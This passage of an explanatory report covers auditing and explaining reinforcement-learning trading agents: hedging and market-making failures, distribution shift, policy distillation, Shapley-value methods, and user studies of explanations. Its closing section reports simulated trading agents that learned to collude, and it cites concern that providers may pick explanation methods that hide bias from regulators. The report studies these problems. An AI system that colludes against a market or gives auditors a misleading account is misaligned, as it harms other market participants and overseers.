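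| Controller | Everything visible | Signal and informed inventory hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| PPO, plain network | −7.06 | −21.68 |
| PPO, network with memory | −39.19 | −24.11 |

The networks' scores can be compared with that of a broker that never trades in the open market. With the game's settings, the uninformed clients' orders alone would leave such a broker with a final position whose square averages about 40, so it would score roughly −40. By that measure, the plain network had learned most of the hedging when it could see everything, though it was still far from the formula. The network with memory did about as badly as a broker that never hedged. It also did better when it saw less, which suggests that its results depended a good deal on chance during training. Another table in the paper gives −5.75 for what seems to be the same plain network, but both figures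 are far from 0.130.

### Why a correct reward wasn't enough

Two explanations can be ruled out. Dividing the session into 5,000 steps changed the best trading rate by only about 0.003. The plain network was also large enough. When Wong and Campajola trained it on the formula's answers instead of on rewards, it stayed within about 2 of the right rate during the simulation. They left the uninformed clients out of this test, but those clients add only one term to the formula.

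They then tested the critic. Its estimates distinguished well between states, accounting for about 93% of the variation in future reward. To test whether it could also distinguish between actions, they compared two trading rates in each of 120 states, one 10 above the agent's choice and one 10 below, and simulated the rest of the session 32 times after each rate. The critic was no better than chance. It gave the higher value to the rate that did better in the simulations in 51.7% of all cases, and in 49.3% of the 71 cases where one rate was clearly better.

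This distinction is hard to learn, because raising the trading rate by 20 for one step out of 5,000 changes the broker's inventory by only 0.004 shares. Anyone who used this critic to explain why the agent chose one rate over a nearby one would have got the direction wrong about half the time.

Too little exploration probably contributed as well. In the easier game, the successful network started with a spread of about 20 around its average trading rate. The agents that faced random client orders started with a spread of 1, so at first they tried little that differed from their current policy. Wong and Campajola think the most plausible cause is a combination of limited exploration and poor value estimates, but they haven't proved it.

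Two of their other experiments show how loosely a reward determines what an agent learns. In one, they multiplied every reward by 100, which doesn't change which policy is best, and the payoff fell for every seed, from an average of −5.75 to −34.99. In the other, they added a term that made the expected reward depend only on how far each action was from the formula's, which comes close to telling the agent the answer. The average payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five runs improved. An auditor could confirm that the reward correctly expressed what the developers wanted and still not know what the agent would do.

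As a remedy, they kept the formula's action fixed and trained PPO to learn only a correction to it, rather than the whole strategy. They tested this by halving the cost of trading, which made the old formula out of date. The old formula earned 0.296, the old formula with PPO's corrections earned 0.302, and a recalculated formula earned 0.530. The corrections improved the result in all five runs, but on average they closed only 2.22% of the gap between the old and recalculated formulas. The corrections had no clear effect when the cost was unchanged or raised by half.

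That gain is small, but the design also makes trades easier to audit. The largest correction in the lower-cost test was 1.41, so an auditor could explain most of a typical trade with the formula and measure the network's contribution.

### A market maker in a one-sided market

Most trading problems have no such formula, but researchers can still control what an agent trains on. In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, Moret and Lillo (2026) built a market maker for a simulated order book in which other traders' orders arrive at random. The market maker quotes one unit at a time on each side, chooses among six pairs of prices and can hold at most eight units, long or short. Its reward is the gain on each trade relative to the midpoint, minus a penalty that grows with the square of its inventory.

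Its network estimates a probability distribution of future reward for each action, whereas Nasdaq's network estimates only the average. It could therefore distinguish between the two bets described earlier that both lose 1.6 ticks on average. But it still picks the action with the highest average, and the distribution doesn't identify the events that would lead to the bad outcomes.

Moret and Lillo trained one agent in a balanced market, where incoming orders were equally likely to be buys or sells. They then tested it in a market where the probability of a buy changed to a new level between 20% and 80% about every 60 orders. Its average loss there was 39% as large as its average profit in the balanced market. When most orders are buys, a market maker keeps selling until it reaches its limit, and then loses money as the price rises. In the session that Moret and Lillo examined closely, the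 agent repeatedly hit its limits. This is a clear case of distribution shift, because the network was the same in both tests and only the orders changed.

A separate agent trained in the switching market made 37% there. Better training conditions may not explain the whole recovery, because this agent also had two extra sources of information: a running estimate of whether orders leaned towards buying or selling, and a measure of how close its own quotes were to trading. It also gave more weight to future rewards. A reward 100 events ahead kept about 90% of its value, against 5% for the agent trained in the balanced market. A typical one-sided spell lasts about 1,800 events. The experiment can't separate these effects. The 100 test sessions also reused the same trained networks, so they don't show how another training run would have turned out.

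The agent from the switching market stayed profitable when Moret and Lillo made the one-sided spells shorter or longer. Its average profit fell by 6.1% when the typical length varied at random, and by 15.8% when successive spells also tended to go the same way. But the probability of a buy stayed between 20% and 80% throughout, so these tests give little evidence of how the agent would perform in a crash in which nearly everyone is selling.

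In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) trained market makers against zero, one, five and seven competitors, and developed a method that shifts weight between trained policies as the market changes. An explanation of such a system's decision also has to cover why one policy had more weight than another at the time.

### What the heat maps show and leave out

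Moret and Lillo tried to explain the agent from the switching market with heat maps. Each map varies two inputs and uses colour to show the Q-value of the best available action. The maps match what a human market maker would expect. The value is highest when the agent holds almost nothing and drops sharply near the inventory limits. Holding shares is worth more when most incoming orders are buys, because the agent can easily sell them. A wide spread helps mainly when inventory is moderate, and helps less when orders are strongly one-sided.

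These maps are a useful check because they would expose an obvious error, such as valuing a full inventory above an empty one. But the agent has nine inputs, and the paper maps only three of the 36 possible pairs. In each map the other seven inputs stay at fixed values, including four units on offer at each price level the agent observes and no imbalance between its own buy and sell quotes. The maps therefore can't show whether the agent behaves differently when one side of the book is nearly empty.

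Some of the fixed values are also implausible in combination with certain values of the inputs that vary. The agent isn't allowed to quote a buy price at its upper inventory limit, so its own quotes can hardly be balanced there. A long run of buy orders would tend to use up the shares on offer, yet the map keeps both sides of the book equally full. The colours in these regions show the network's outputs for situations that would rarely or never occur.

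The maps also show only how good a state is, not what the agent does in it. Two neighbouring squares can have almost the same colour even if the best action is to improve the buy price in one and the sell price in the other. A map of the chosen action would be more useful to someone investigating a particular quote.

### Market makers that learned not to trade

Some learned policies are easy to describe. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train a market maker and an execution agent together on a replay of Amazon's order book from 2024. In one version, the market maker had eight options and learned to choose not to quote at all most of the time. Otherwise, it placed an order far from the market on one side and an aggressive order on the other.

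Mohl and colleagues trace this to the reward, which added up trading gains and losses without dividing by the amount traded. Suppose every available way of quoting loses 0.1 ticks a share on average. Trading 1,000 shares then loses 100 ticks, trading 10 loses 1, and not trading loses nothing. An extra penalty for holding inventory made the agent trade even less.

They also suspect the simulator, which cancelled the agent's outstanding orders at each step. On an exchange that fills orders at the same price by time of arrival, an agent that keeps losing its place in the queue will struggle to make money. If no way of quoting was profitable under those conditions, the agent was right to stay out of the market. Dividing the reward by volume would have removed the incentive to trade less, but it wouldn't have made quoting profitable. The agent did markedly worse when they gave it a set of actions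 that forced it to quote at every step.

The trained market maker mostly didn't make a market, and it still lost about 0.2 ticks on average. This was better than the standard formula it competed against, so a firm that looked only at that comparison might have thought it had a good market maker.

The execution agent's behavior is harder to explain. It finished its orders much faster than a schedule that spreads trades evenly over time, yet cost up to a fifth of a tick less. Mohl and colleagues had a record of every action, but their explanation for the saving was still a guess. They call the agent far more aggressive than the schedule, but also suggest that it saved money by trading more passively. Both could be true if it started early and waited for better prices on each order.

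### Same code, different seeds

The random seed can greatly affect profits as well as single decisions. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) reports three runs of a PPO program that searches for trading signals. With the same settings and test data, the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was +1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another. By contrast, *PPO-HRAP* (2026) reports that returns varied little across five seeds for a trading agent that combines PPO with a built-in guide to market conditions. The guide may have reduced the variation, since it gives every run the same starting point.

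This research commonly uses only five runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a study of video-game agents in which comparisons based on five runs per task indicated improvements that weren't real more than half the time.

It would be more revealing to know how differently two agents can behave while earning the same amount, but there is little evidence on this from finance. In a trading task from *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of RL test problems, PPO learned three significantly different policies from three random seeds, but this doesn't show that they were equally good.

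Research outside finance has gone further. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note that agents from separate training runs can earn similar rewards but behave differently and fail in different ways. They measure this as the average difference between two policies' action probabilities in the states that trained policies visit. To reduce it, they train two critics in each run and make the agent's actions more random where the critics' estimates differ, which helps keep an accidental preference from becoming fixed early in training. On 18 simulated control tasks, this cut the difference between runs by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variance in rewards, though learning took somewhat longer. The method may not work as well on market data, which are much noisier.

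The opposite can happen too. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) found policies that visited the same states and took the same actions but had different feature attributions. A firm could therefore retrain an agent, see no change in its trades, and get a different explanation of which inputs mattered. Counting differences in decisions, as an investigator could with Nasdaq's weekly versions, avoids mistaking a new explanation for a change in behavior.

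### Predicting results on unfamiliar stocks

Researchers can sometimes measure how a trading policy performs outside its training data. *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) studies a choice every execution algorithm must make, whether to wait in the queue for a better price or pay the spread and trade now. Tran and Yu trained policies on 2019 data from 954 Nasdaq stocks and tested them, unchanged, on stocks that were not in the training data.

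Tran and Yu describe each stock in its own units. They measure time by the average gap between trades, size by the average trade size, and price by the average spread, all taken from the previous 30 minutes. Suppose one stock trades every second in lots of 100, and another trades every 20 seconds in lots of 50. Selling 200 shares of the first in 30 seconds is the same task as selling 100 shares of the second in ten minutes, because each means selling two average trades' worth within 30 average gaps. They prove that if two markets are statistically identical in these units, and fixed quantities such as the tick and the fees also match once rescaled, then any policy that uses the units has the same expected cost in both.

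Real stocks only roughly meet those conditions, but the policy still performed about as predicted. On 1,964 new stocks in 2020–21, its costs were within 0.002 spreads per share of the costs of a policy whose training had included them. On 2,629 stocks in 2025–26, the difference was 0.001. Tran and Yu had decided beforehand to count any difference under 0.015 as a match. The policy also roughly matched locally trained policies on cryptocurrencies, by a looser standard, and on a second stock exchange when all orders were weighted equally.

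A small difference is weak evidence by itself. Each new stock made up only about one two-thousandth of the other policy's training data, so including it could hardly have helped, and policies with worse inputs passed the same test. Other results are more convincing. A policy trained only on five days of a stock's own data cost 0.085 spreads more per share than the general one. Giving the general policy another stock's units raised its cost by 0.058, so it was using the units.

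Tran and Yu could predict which kind of change was risky, but not which stocks it would hurt. They tried to forecast the stocks by replaying 22 simple trading rules on each, but the forecasts had almost no correlation with the losses. No version fully handled spreads outside its training range. The tests also compared average costs, which can be the same for two policies that choose different actions. Because the tests replayed historical orders, other traders never reacted to the policy's actions.

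### Telling the causes of failure apart

A trading agent can perform poorly because its reward favours the wrong behaviour, training didn't find the behaviour the reward favours, the simulator was wrong, or conditions changed after training. The losses may look similar in each case, but some simple comparisons can help identify the cause.

An auditor can tell a bad reward from failed training by running a simple, sensible policy in the firm's simulator and scoring it with the agent's own reward. If the simple policy scores higher than the agent, training has fallen short. This happened with the broker, where the formula scored far higher than the policy PPO had found. If the agent scores higher but behaves badly, the fault is in the reward or the simulator, as with the market maker that hardly traded. The auditor needs the firm's reward and simulator for this test, but doesn't need to understand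 the network. Someone who sees only the trades can notice that a market maker rarely quotes, but can't tell why. Showing that poor exploration is the cause takes more access, because someone has to retrain the agent with wider exploration and see whether it improves.

If a simulator is inaccurate, live results differ from its forecasts even on ordinary days. Outsiders can detect the difference if the firm publishes its forecasts, as Nasdaq did, but they can't easily tell which assumption was wrong.

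Distribution shift is the easiest of these problems to spot from trading records, because the agent does well in familiar conditions and badly when they change. For example, a market maker might get stuck at its inventory limit during a run of buying. A firm may catch the problem before the losses start if it records the range of every input during training and raises an alarm when a live value falls outside it. This alarm won't catch unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, such as a wide spread and a full order book that might each have been common in training but never occurred together.

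## Explaining a trading agent with a simpler model

An auditor may know that an agent works without knowing what rule it follows. One way to find out is policy distillation, which means training a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the agent and then examining the surrogate. The surrogate might be a weighted sum of the inputs, a short formula or a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions.

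### A trading agent reduced to one comparison

In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) distilled an agent that traded a single financial instrument. Its state contained the time, prices and trading volumes from an order book. At each step it could hold one unit, hold nothing, or short one unit. The reward was the position multiplied by the next price change, so an agent that was short while the price fell from 101 to 100 earned 1.

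The agent used a separate boosted-tree model to estimate the Q-value of each action. Dispoto and colleagues trained it with fitted Q-iteration, which normally refits the Q-values over many rounds, with each round taking in rewards further ahead. They stopped after one round, when the estimates covered only the next reward, because more rounds brought little or no benefit. This is to be expected because changing position was free and the agent's orders didn't move the price, so its current action couldn't affect later rewards. In effect, the agent was forecasting the next price change, which is easier to explain than a drawn-out sale in which each decision affects the next.

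The copy is trained on a record of the agent's states, actions and Q-values. The copy multiplies each input by a weight, adds up a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to match the agent's probabilities and to favour actions with a high advantage. An action's advantage here is its Q-value minus the value of following the agent's policy.

The second aim matters because most trading decisions have little effect on profit. Suppose the right choice is worth 0.01 ticks in each of 99 quiet states and 5 ticks in one busy state. A copy that got only the busy state wrong would agree with the agent in 99% of states but lose more than four fifths of the gain.

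Dispoto and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the copy's performance, but this guarantee is weak when rewards far in the future matter. If γ is 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The guarantee would still allow a copy to earn about 50 less than the agent if their action probabilities differed by a total of 0.01 in a single state.

The trained copy gave large weights to just two inputs, the quantity at the highest bid and the quantity at the lowest offer. The weights were close in size and opposite in sign, so the policy came down to a simple rule:

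- if the quantity at the best bid is larger, buy
- if the quantity at the best offer is larger, go short.

The copy buys when 800 shares are bid for at 100.00 and 300 are on offer at 100.02. The reason for this rule is obvious, since a queue of waiting buyers suggests that the price is about to rise. The boosted trees' importance scores had been much less helpful, because most of the inputs scored as important.

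### What the copy kept and what it lost

Dispoto and colleagues plot the profits of the agent and the copy over six random seeds. They call the copy's performance satisfactory but don't state what share of the agent's profit it kept.

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), a study from outside trading, measures how much performance is lost when a readable copy replaces an RL controller. In a simulation based on data from Norther, a Belgian offshore wind farm, the original controller cut electricity imbalance costs by 93% and the copy cut them by 82%. The copy kept 88% of the saving, but its remaining costs were more than two and a half times those of the original.

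A bigger problem, noted in the paper, is that the trading rule is profitable only without transaction costs. Suppose the spread is two ticks and a large queue of buyers predicts a price rise of 0.3 ticks. The agent in the study would earn 0.3 ticks, while a real trader who paid the spread would lose 1.7.

Adding trading costs would also change the task. The agent would need its current position as an input, because only changing that position would incur a cost, and it would have to plan several steps ahead to decide whether a trade was worth the cost. Doing nothing would often be the best action. The policy of an agent trained on that task might not reduce to one comparison, so the rule may be short as much because of the simplified market as because of the method.

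Even within the simplified market, the rule describes the agent only approximately, because it was drawn from the copy. When the copy and the agent choose different actions, the rule explains the agent's choice wrongly or not at all. An auditor should therefore ask how often the two agree and in which states they disagree, because a 5% disagreement rate is much less worrying if it is spread evenly over ordinary days than if it is concentrated in market crashes.

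### Short formulas for a hedging agent

A second case shows that even a small gap can matter. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (Zernikov, 2026) studies agents that hedge call options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A call option is the right to buy at a fixed price, so its value rises and falls with the index. A holder can offset these changes by shorting a fraction of the index. If the fraction is 0.50 and the index falls by 10 points, the option loses about 5 and the short position gains 5.

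The Black-Scholes formula is the standard way to calculate the fraction. Zernikov's agents learned their own fractions from historical option prices, with a reward that penalised daily losses and ignored daily gains. For each year from 2015 to 2023, he tested an agent trained only on earlier data. The agents usually shorted a smaller fraction than the formula gives. Shorting less can work partly because traders often expect larger price swings when the index falls, which makes options more valuable and reduces the loss.

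Zernikov then searched for a short formula to describe each agent's departure from Black-Scholes. For 2016 it was:

correction = σ × (eᵐ − 2.949)

Here σ is the volatility implied by the option's price, and m is roughly the index level divided by the price at which the holder can buy. With m = 1 and σ = 0.2, the correction is about −0.046, so a Black-Scholes fraction of 0.50 becomes 0.454. Anyone can check this calculation and repeat it for other values.

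In the test years, the formulas' fractions had an average correlation of 0.995 with the agents' fractions and an average error of 0.021. Those figures overstate how well the formulas explain the agents, because each formula starts from Black-Scholes and only has to describe the correction to it. Averaged over the nine years, the agents' fractions were about 0.03 below Black-Scholes, so the error is about two thirds as large as the correction. This comparison is rough, because departures above and below Black-Scholes partly cancel in that average. In 2017, the agent's fraction was only 0.009 below Black-Scholes on average, and the formula's error was 0.036.

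Tiny differences in policy also affected the reward. When Zernikov smoothed out small irregularities in the agents' policies, the fractions moved by only 0.006 on average, but the reward improved significantly in three of the nine years. When he traded the formulas, they beat Black-Scholes by about twice as much as the agents did on average, though they did worse than the agent in 2022. A formula can therefore track an agent closely and still be a poor guide to how much the agent will earn.

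The formulas were most useful for understanding a failure. The index fell by 19.9% in 2022, and higher volatility cushioned the option's losses much less than usual. On days when the index and the option both fell, the agent's short position recovered only 92% of the option's loss, compared with about 101% for Black-Scholes. The formula for that year failed too. But someone with a formula like the one for 2016 could have worked out the danger in advance, though not that it would arise in 2022. Under that formula, if the index falls by 10 points and volatility doesn't change, the hedge gains only 4.54 when the option loses 5.

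### How Shapley values divide the credit

Feature attribution works directly on the original agent, without a simpler copy. The most common methods use Shapley values, as Nasdaq did for its timer. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do it alone, so each gets a third of the credit despite the unequal seats.

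For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every group C of the other inputs, |C| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(C) is the model's output when only that group is known. The second bracket is the change in output when input i joins the group. The first bracket weights that change so that the sum is an average over every order in which the inputs could become known. The values for all the inputs add up to the difference between the output when every input is known and the output when none is.

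The number of groups doubles with each added input. Moret and Lillo's market maker had nine inputs, which makes 512 groups. Nasdaq's timer, with 142 inputs, has more than 5 × 10⁴². For large models, software has to estimate the values from a sample of these groups.

A model needs all its inputs to produce an output, so someone also has to decide how to fill in the unknown ones, a problem that more computing power doesn't solve. The marginal method uses values from each unknown input's usual range, ignoring the known inputs. The conditional method uses only values that would normally occur alongside the known inputs.

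Take a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, in a world where x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 4 today, and both average 0. The two methods give these outputs:

| Known inputs | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

They differ when only x₂ is known. The marginal method replaces x₁ with values from its usual range, and the output averages 0. The conditional method takes into account that x₁ must be 4 if x₂ is 4. With two inputs, there are two possible orders, and each gets half the weight:

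- Marginal: x₁ gets ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (4 − 0) = 4, and x₂ gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (4 − 4) = 0.
- Conditional: x₁ gets ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (4 − 4) = 2, and x₂ also gets 2.

### Why the choice matters in markets

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither method is better in general. The marginal method describes how the model calculates its output, while the conditional method describes what information the output reflects.

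Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the same share price from two data feeds, and three models output x₁, x₂ and their average, respectively. While both feeds work, the models give identical outputs, and the conditional method assigns 2 to x₁ and 2 to x₂ in every model. The marginal method assigns 4 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 4 in the second, and 2 and 2 in the third. If the second feed freezes, the first model is unaffected, the second uses an old price, and the third averages a current price with an old one. A firm that wants to prepare for this failure needs the marginal values.

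But the marginal method tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a price of 4 on one feed and −3 on the other. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots two correlated inputs, and some of the test points lie far from any training data. A neural network's output at such points may have little to do with how it behaves in real markets. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional method for this reason.

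The conditional method suits a compliance officer who wants to know whether an agent's trades reflect clients' confidential orders. Even if the agent never reads the input containing those orders, another input may carry the same information. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that conditional values can reveal such hidden dependencies but are much harder to estimate.

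This matters in markets because inputs often move together. The bid and the offer usually rise and fall together, and many systems, including Nasdaq's, measure similar quantities over overlapping periods. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) warns that trading signals can be strongly related, and that explanations can mislead when they treat correlated inputs as independent. If a report gives Shapley values without naming the method used to calculate them, the reader cannot tell whether an input with no credit is irrelevant or just redundant.

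### An action, a value or a whole sequence

Anyone explaining an RL agent must also decide what the credit is for. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour and a prediction of the outcome. Their example is a vehicle that passes two junctions, each with a sign showing a direction and a distance. It turns right at the first junction, though turning left would be just as quick, and it must turn left at the second. The total future reward is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

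At the first junction, the conditional method gives three different answers:

| What the credit is for | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Turning right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| The reward that follows | 0 | 0 |
| The predicted reward | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and both of its parts contribute to the increase. It has no effect on the reward, because the two routes are equally good. It lowers the predicted reward from 8.5, the average for the two junctions, to 8, because it shows that the vehicle is still at the first junction.

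A trading firm could likewise confuse the different effects of a wide spread. The spread might make an agent wait, even though waiting and selling turn out to cost the same, and it might also lower the forecast for the whole order. An analyst who reported only one of these findings could call the spread decisive, irrelevant or harmful. Such effects are easily mixed up. Nasdaq's Shapley values, for example, divided the credit for the highest Q-value, not for the choice between actions.

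Explaining a whole sequence of decisions is harder still. Suppose an execution algorithm has ten minutes to sell a block of shares. If it can't see the time remaining for one decision, it can make up for a mistake at the next, but if it can never see the time, it may miss the deadline. The outcome method that Beechey and colleagues propose hides inputs only in the state under study and restores them everywhere else, so it would miss most of the clock's importance to the sequence.

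### Testing whether explanations are right

A standard test of an explanation is to remove the inputs it ranks highest and measure how far the agent's performance falls. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this test and its counterpart, in which removing the unimportant inputs should make little difference. Both tests have the same problem as the data-feed example. If an agent averages two copies of the same price, replacing one copy creates a state that never occurred in training, and performance may fall because the state is unfamiliar.

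A more demanding test is whether an explanation lets someone predict what the agent will do in new states. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses this test in 41 scenarios, which include "why" and "what if" questions. The scores are useful only for comparing explanations under the same evaluator, and the paper warns against reading a score of 0.46 as meaning that 46% of an explanation is true. The scores also need a separate measure of how informative an explanation is, since a vague statement is easy to get right.

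People may do badly even with technically sound explanations. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four different goals in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, one of which was to lose a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its decision, a task in which guessing would be right 25% of the time.

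| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards it expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Feature attribution, as a heat map | 22.5% |

Participants did better than guessing with the reward summary mainly because only the agent that tried to lose had negative rewards. With feature attribution, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation were unrelated to how often they were right.

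The participants were members of the public looking at a game, and a trader might do better with a chart of familiar market inputs. This was also a hard test for feature attribution, because it describes an agent's next action rather than its goal. But a supervisor may well need to know an agent's goal, and ranking inputs was the most common explainability method in the Bank of England's 2024 survey.

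There is less evidence from finance. In a master's thesis at the University of Malta, *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, Portelli (2026) used attribution methods and decision-tree copies to explain RL agents that traded the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. Portelli reports that small trees imitated the agents with "credible fidelity". The 12 participants in a study found charts combined with written explanations clear, moderately trustworthy and helpful. But Towers and colleagues found that people's opinions of explanations don't show whether they have understood the agent.

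Some researchers assess how easy a copy is to understand without testing it on people. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) converts different kinds of copies into a common programming language and estimates how easily a person could work through each one. This makes it practical to compare many copies, but their accuracy still has to be tested separately, because a program can be easy to follow and still imitate the agent badly.

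### Why a plausible explanation is hard to refute

*Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) reports that the Treasury-bill spread (an interest-rate measure) and recent volatility had the largest Shapley values in a portfolio agent's decisions. It concludes that the agent was following meaningful economic patterns rather than spurious correlations. This explanation can persuade readers even though it has not passed a test.

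The Shapley values can't support that conclusion. They show which inputs changed the agent's decisions, but not whether those inputs help predict future returns. An agent trained on randomly shuffled returns would also have a most influential input. If that input were the Treasury-bill spread, an analyst could interpret it the same way.

A firm can check whether the agent relies on the spread by changing that input and running the agent again. This test doesn't use market returns, so noise in the market doesn't affect it. Testing whether the spread is a good reason to trade does require returns, which vary so much that the answer can take decades. Suppose using the spread adds 2 percentage points to a portfolio's annual return, which has a standard deviation of 10 points. After n years, the standard error of the average return is 10/√n points. The 2-point effect would be twice the standard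 error only after 100 years, and the market would have changed long before then.

Firms can reduce the noise by comparing two policies on the same days, so that shared market movements cancel out. Zernikov compared his agents with Black-Scholes this way, using between 75 and 759 test episodes a year. The agents earned significantly more reward in five of the nine years and significantly less in one. In the other three, the difference could have been due to chance. This tested whether the agents did better, which is easier to establish than why. Zernikov describes his evidence on the causes of the failures as diagnostic, because he could observe how prices and volatility moved together but couldn't rerun 2022 with a different volatility.

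An explanation also has to trace returns to their source. An input can have a large effect on a portfolio's holdings and still reduce its profit, for example by causing frequent, costly trades. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* therefore follows each input's effect from the model's output through the holdings and the amount of trading to the return after costs.

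Because so little can rule an explanation out, people can choose the one that suits them. Wilson (2025) notes in *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the investment professionals' body CFA Institute, that different methods can explain the same decision differently. She also cites research suggesting that AI providers may pick whichever method hides a bias or helps to win a regulator's approval. A firm could guard against this by deciding, before it looks at the output, which method to use and what result would count against the explanation.

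### Should firms use readable models from the start?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She pointed out that an explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. Where the two differ, the explanation is wrong about what the model does. She also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the inputs already have a clear meaning.

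The usual reply is that readable models perform worse. The wind-farm controller supports this, since its readable copy's savings were 11 percentage points lower. Another reply is that a firm can test and limit a system it can't read, which is roughly how the SEC justified approving Nasdaq's timer.

Several of the trading results support Rudin's argument. In the broker game, the readable formula scored far higher than any network trained with PPO. Zernikov's formulas earned a higher average reward than the agents they were derived from. Noise also strengthens her argument, because when the data can't separate good models from slightly worse ones, a simple model is more likely to be among those that do equally well.

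But Zernikov derived his formulas from the opaque agents, so he would not have had them without training those agents. He also tested a readable alternative fitted directly to the data, a correction to Black-Scholes in the style of the finance researchers John Hull and Alan White. It improved on Black-Scholes in several years, but its downside variance, a measure of how widely the losses spread, was on average about 28% higher than the agents'. This comparison isn't a fair test of Rudin's position, because the correction was not designed for the agents' reward. A better test would search directly for short formulas that earn the most reward, without copying an agent.

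These cases suggest a compromise in which a firm trains an opaque agent, extracts a readable rule from it and trades with the rule. The firm would have an exact description of the system in use, and could still run the agent in the background to see where the two disagree. Readability would not make the system safe, since Zernikov's formulas were readable and still failed in 2022. It is also unclear whether the approach would work for harder tasks, because Zernikov set transaction costs to zero, as did Dispoto and colleagues.

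If the simpler copy earns noticeably less than the agent, the firm will be tempted to trade with the agent and show the copy to its auditors. But all of the agent's extra profit comes from decisions where it acts differently from the copy, and the copy can't explain those.

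## Trading agents that learn to collude or manipulate

A surrogate model or a set of Shapley values describes one agent, but when several agents learn in the same market, each one's trades change the prices the others learn from. Together they can behave in a way that nobody programmed. The best-studied case is collusion, in which competitors compete less aggressively and share the higher profits. Economists first found learned collusion in simulated shops. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues studied pricing programs that used Q-learning. The programs settled on high prices and responded to a price cut with temporary cuts of their own. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work, the leading concern about learning traders is that they will also learn to collude in financial markets.

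Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading agents learn to collude in a simulated securities market. The working paper had not passed peer review when it came out in July 2025, though the *American Economic Review* had invited them to revise and resubmit it.

### A market with a few informed traders

The simulated market runs for millions of periods. In each period, people trade a new asset that expires at the end of it, much like an option on its last day. There are four kinds of participant:

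- Informed speculators know exactly what the asset will pay. They stand for hedge funds with good forecasts, and the main experiments have two of them.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
- Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, without asking why it moved.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and noise orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price. It wants to avoid both a large inventory and a price far from the asset's true value.

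Only the speculators are RL agents. Each speculator's reward is its profit for the period, (value − price) × quantity. By placing a larger order, a speculator earns the margin (value − price) on more units, but the order also moves the price, which shrinks the margin for both speculators.

Suppose the asset is worth 12 cents more than usual and each unit bought raises the price by 1 cent. If the two speculators compete, each buys 4 units. The price rises by 8 cents, which leaves a profit of 4 cents per unit, so each earns 16 cents. Neither can earn more by changing only its own order, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If they act as a cartel, each buys only 3 units. The price rises by 6 cents, and each earns 3 × 6 = 18 cents. But either member can earn more by cheating. If one buys 4.5 units while the other still buys 3, the price rises by 7.5 cents. The cheat earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25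 cents, and the other earns 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 cents.

Dou and colleagues score collusion by where profits fall between these two benchmarks:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example, a profit of 17.5 gives Δ = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The agents averaged roughly that score in one of the two main experiments, where their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

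The score is weak evidence by itself. The agents choose among 15 order sizes, from just below the cartel's to just above the competitive one (2.9 to 4.1 units in the example). Two traders choosing among these sizes at random would earn about 17.4 each on average and score 0.68. The case for collusion therefore depends mainly on how the agents respond to each other.

### A table of 46,500 numbers

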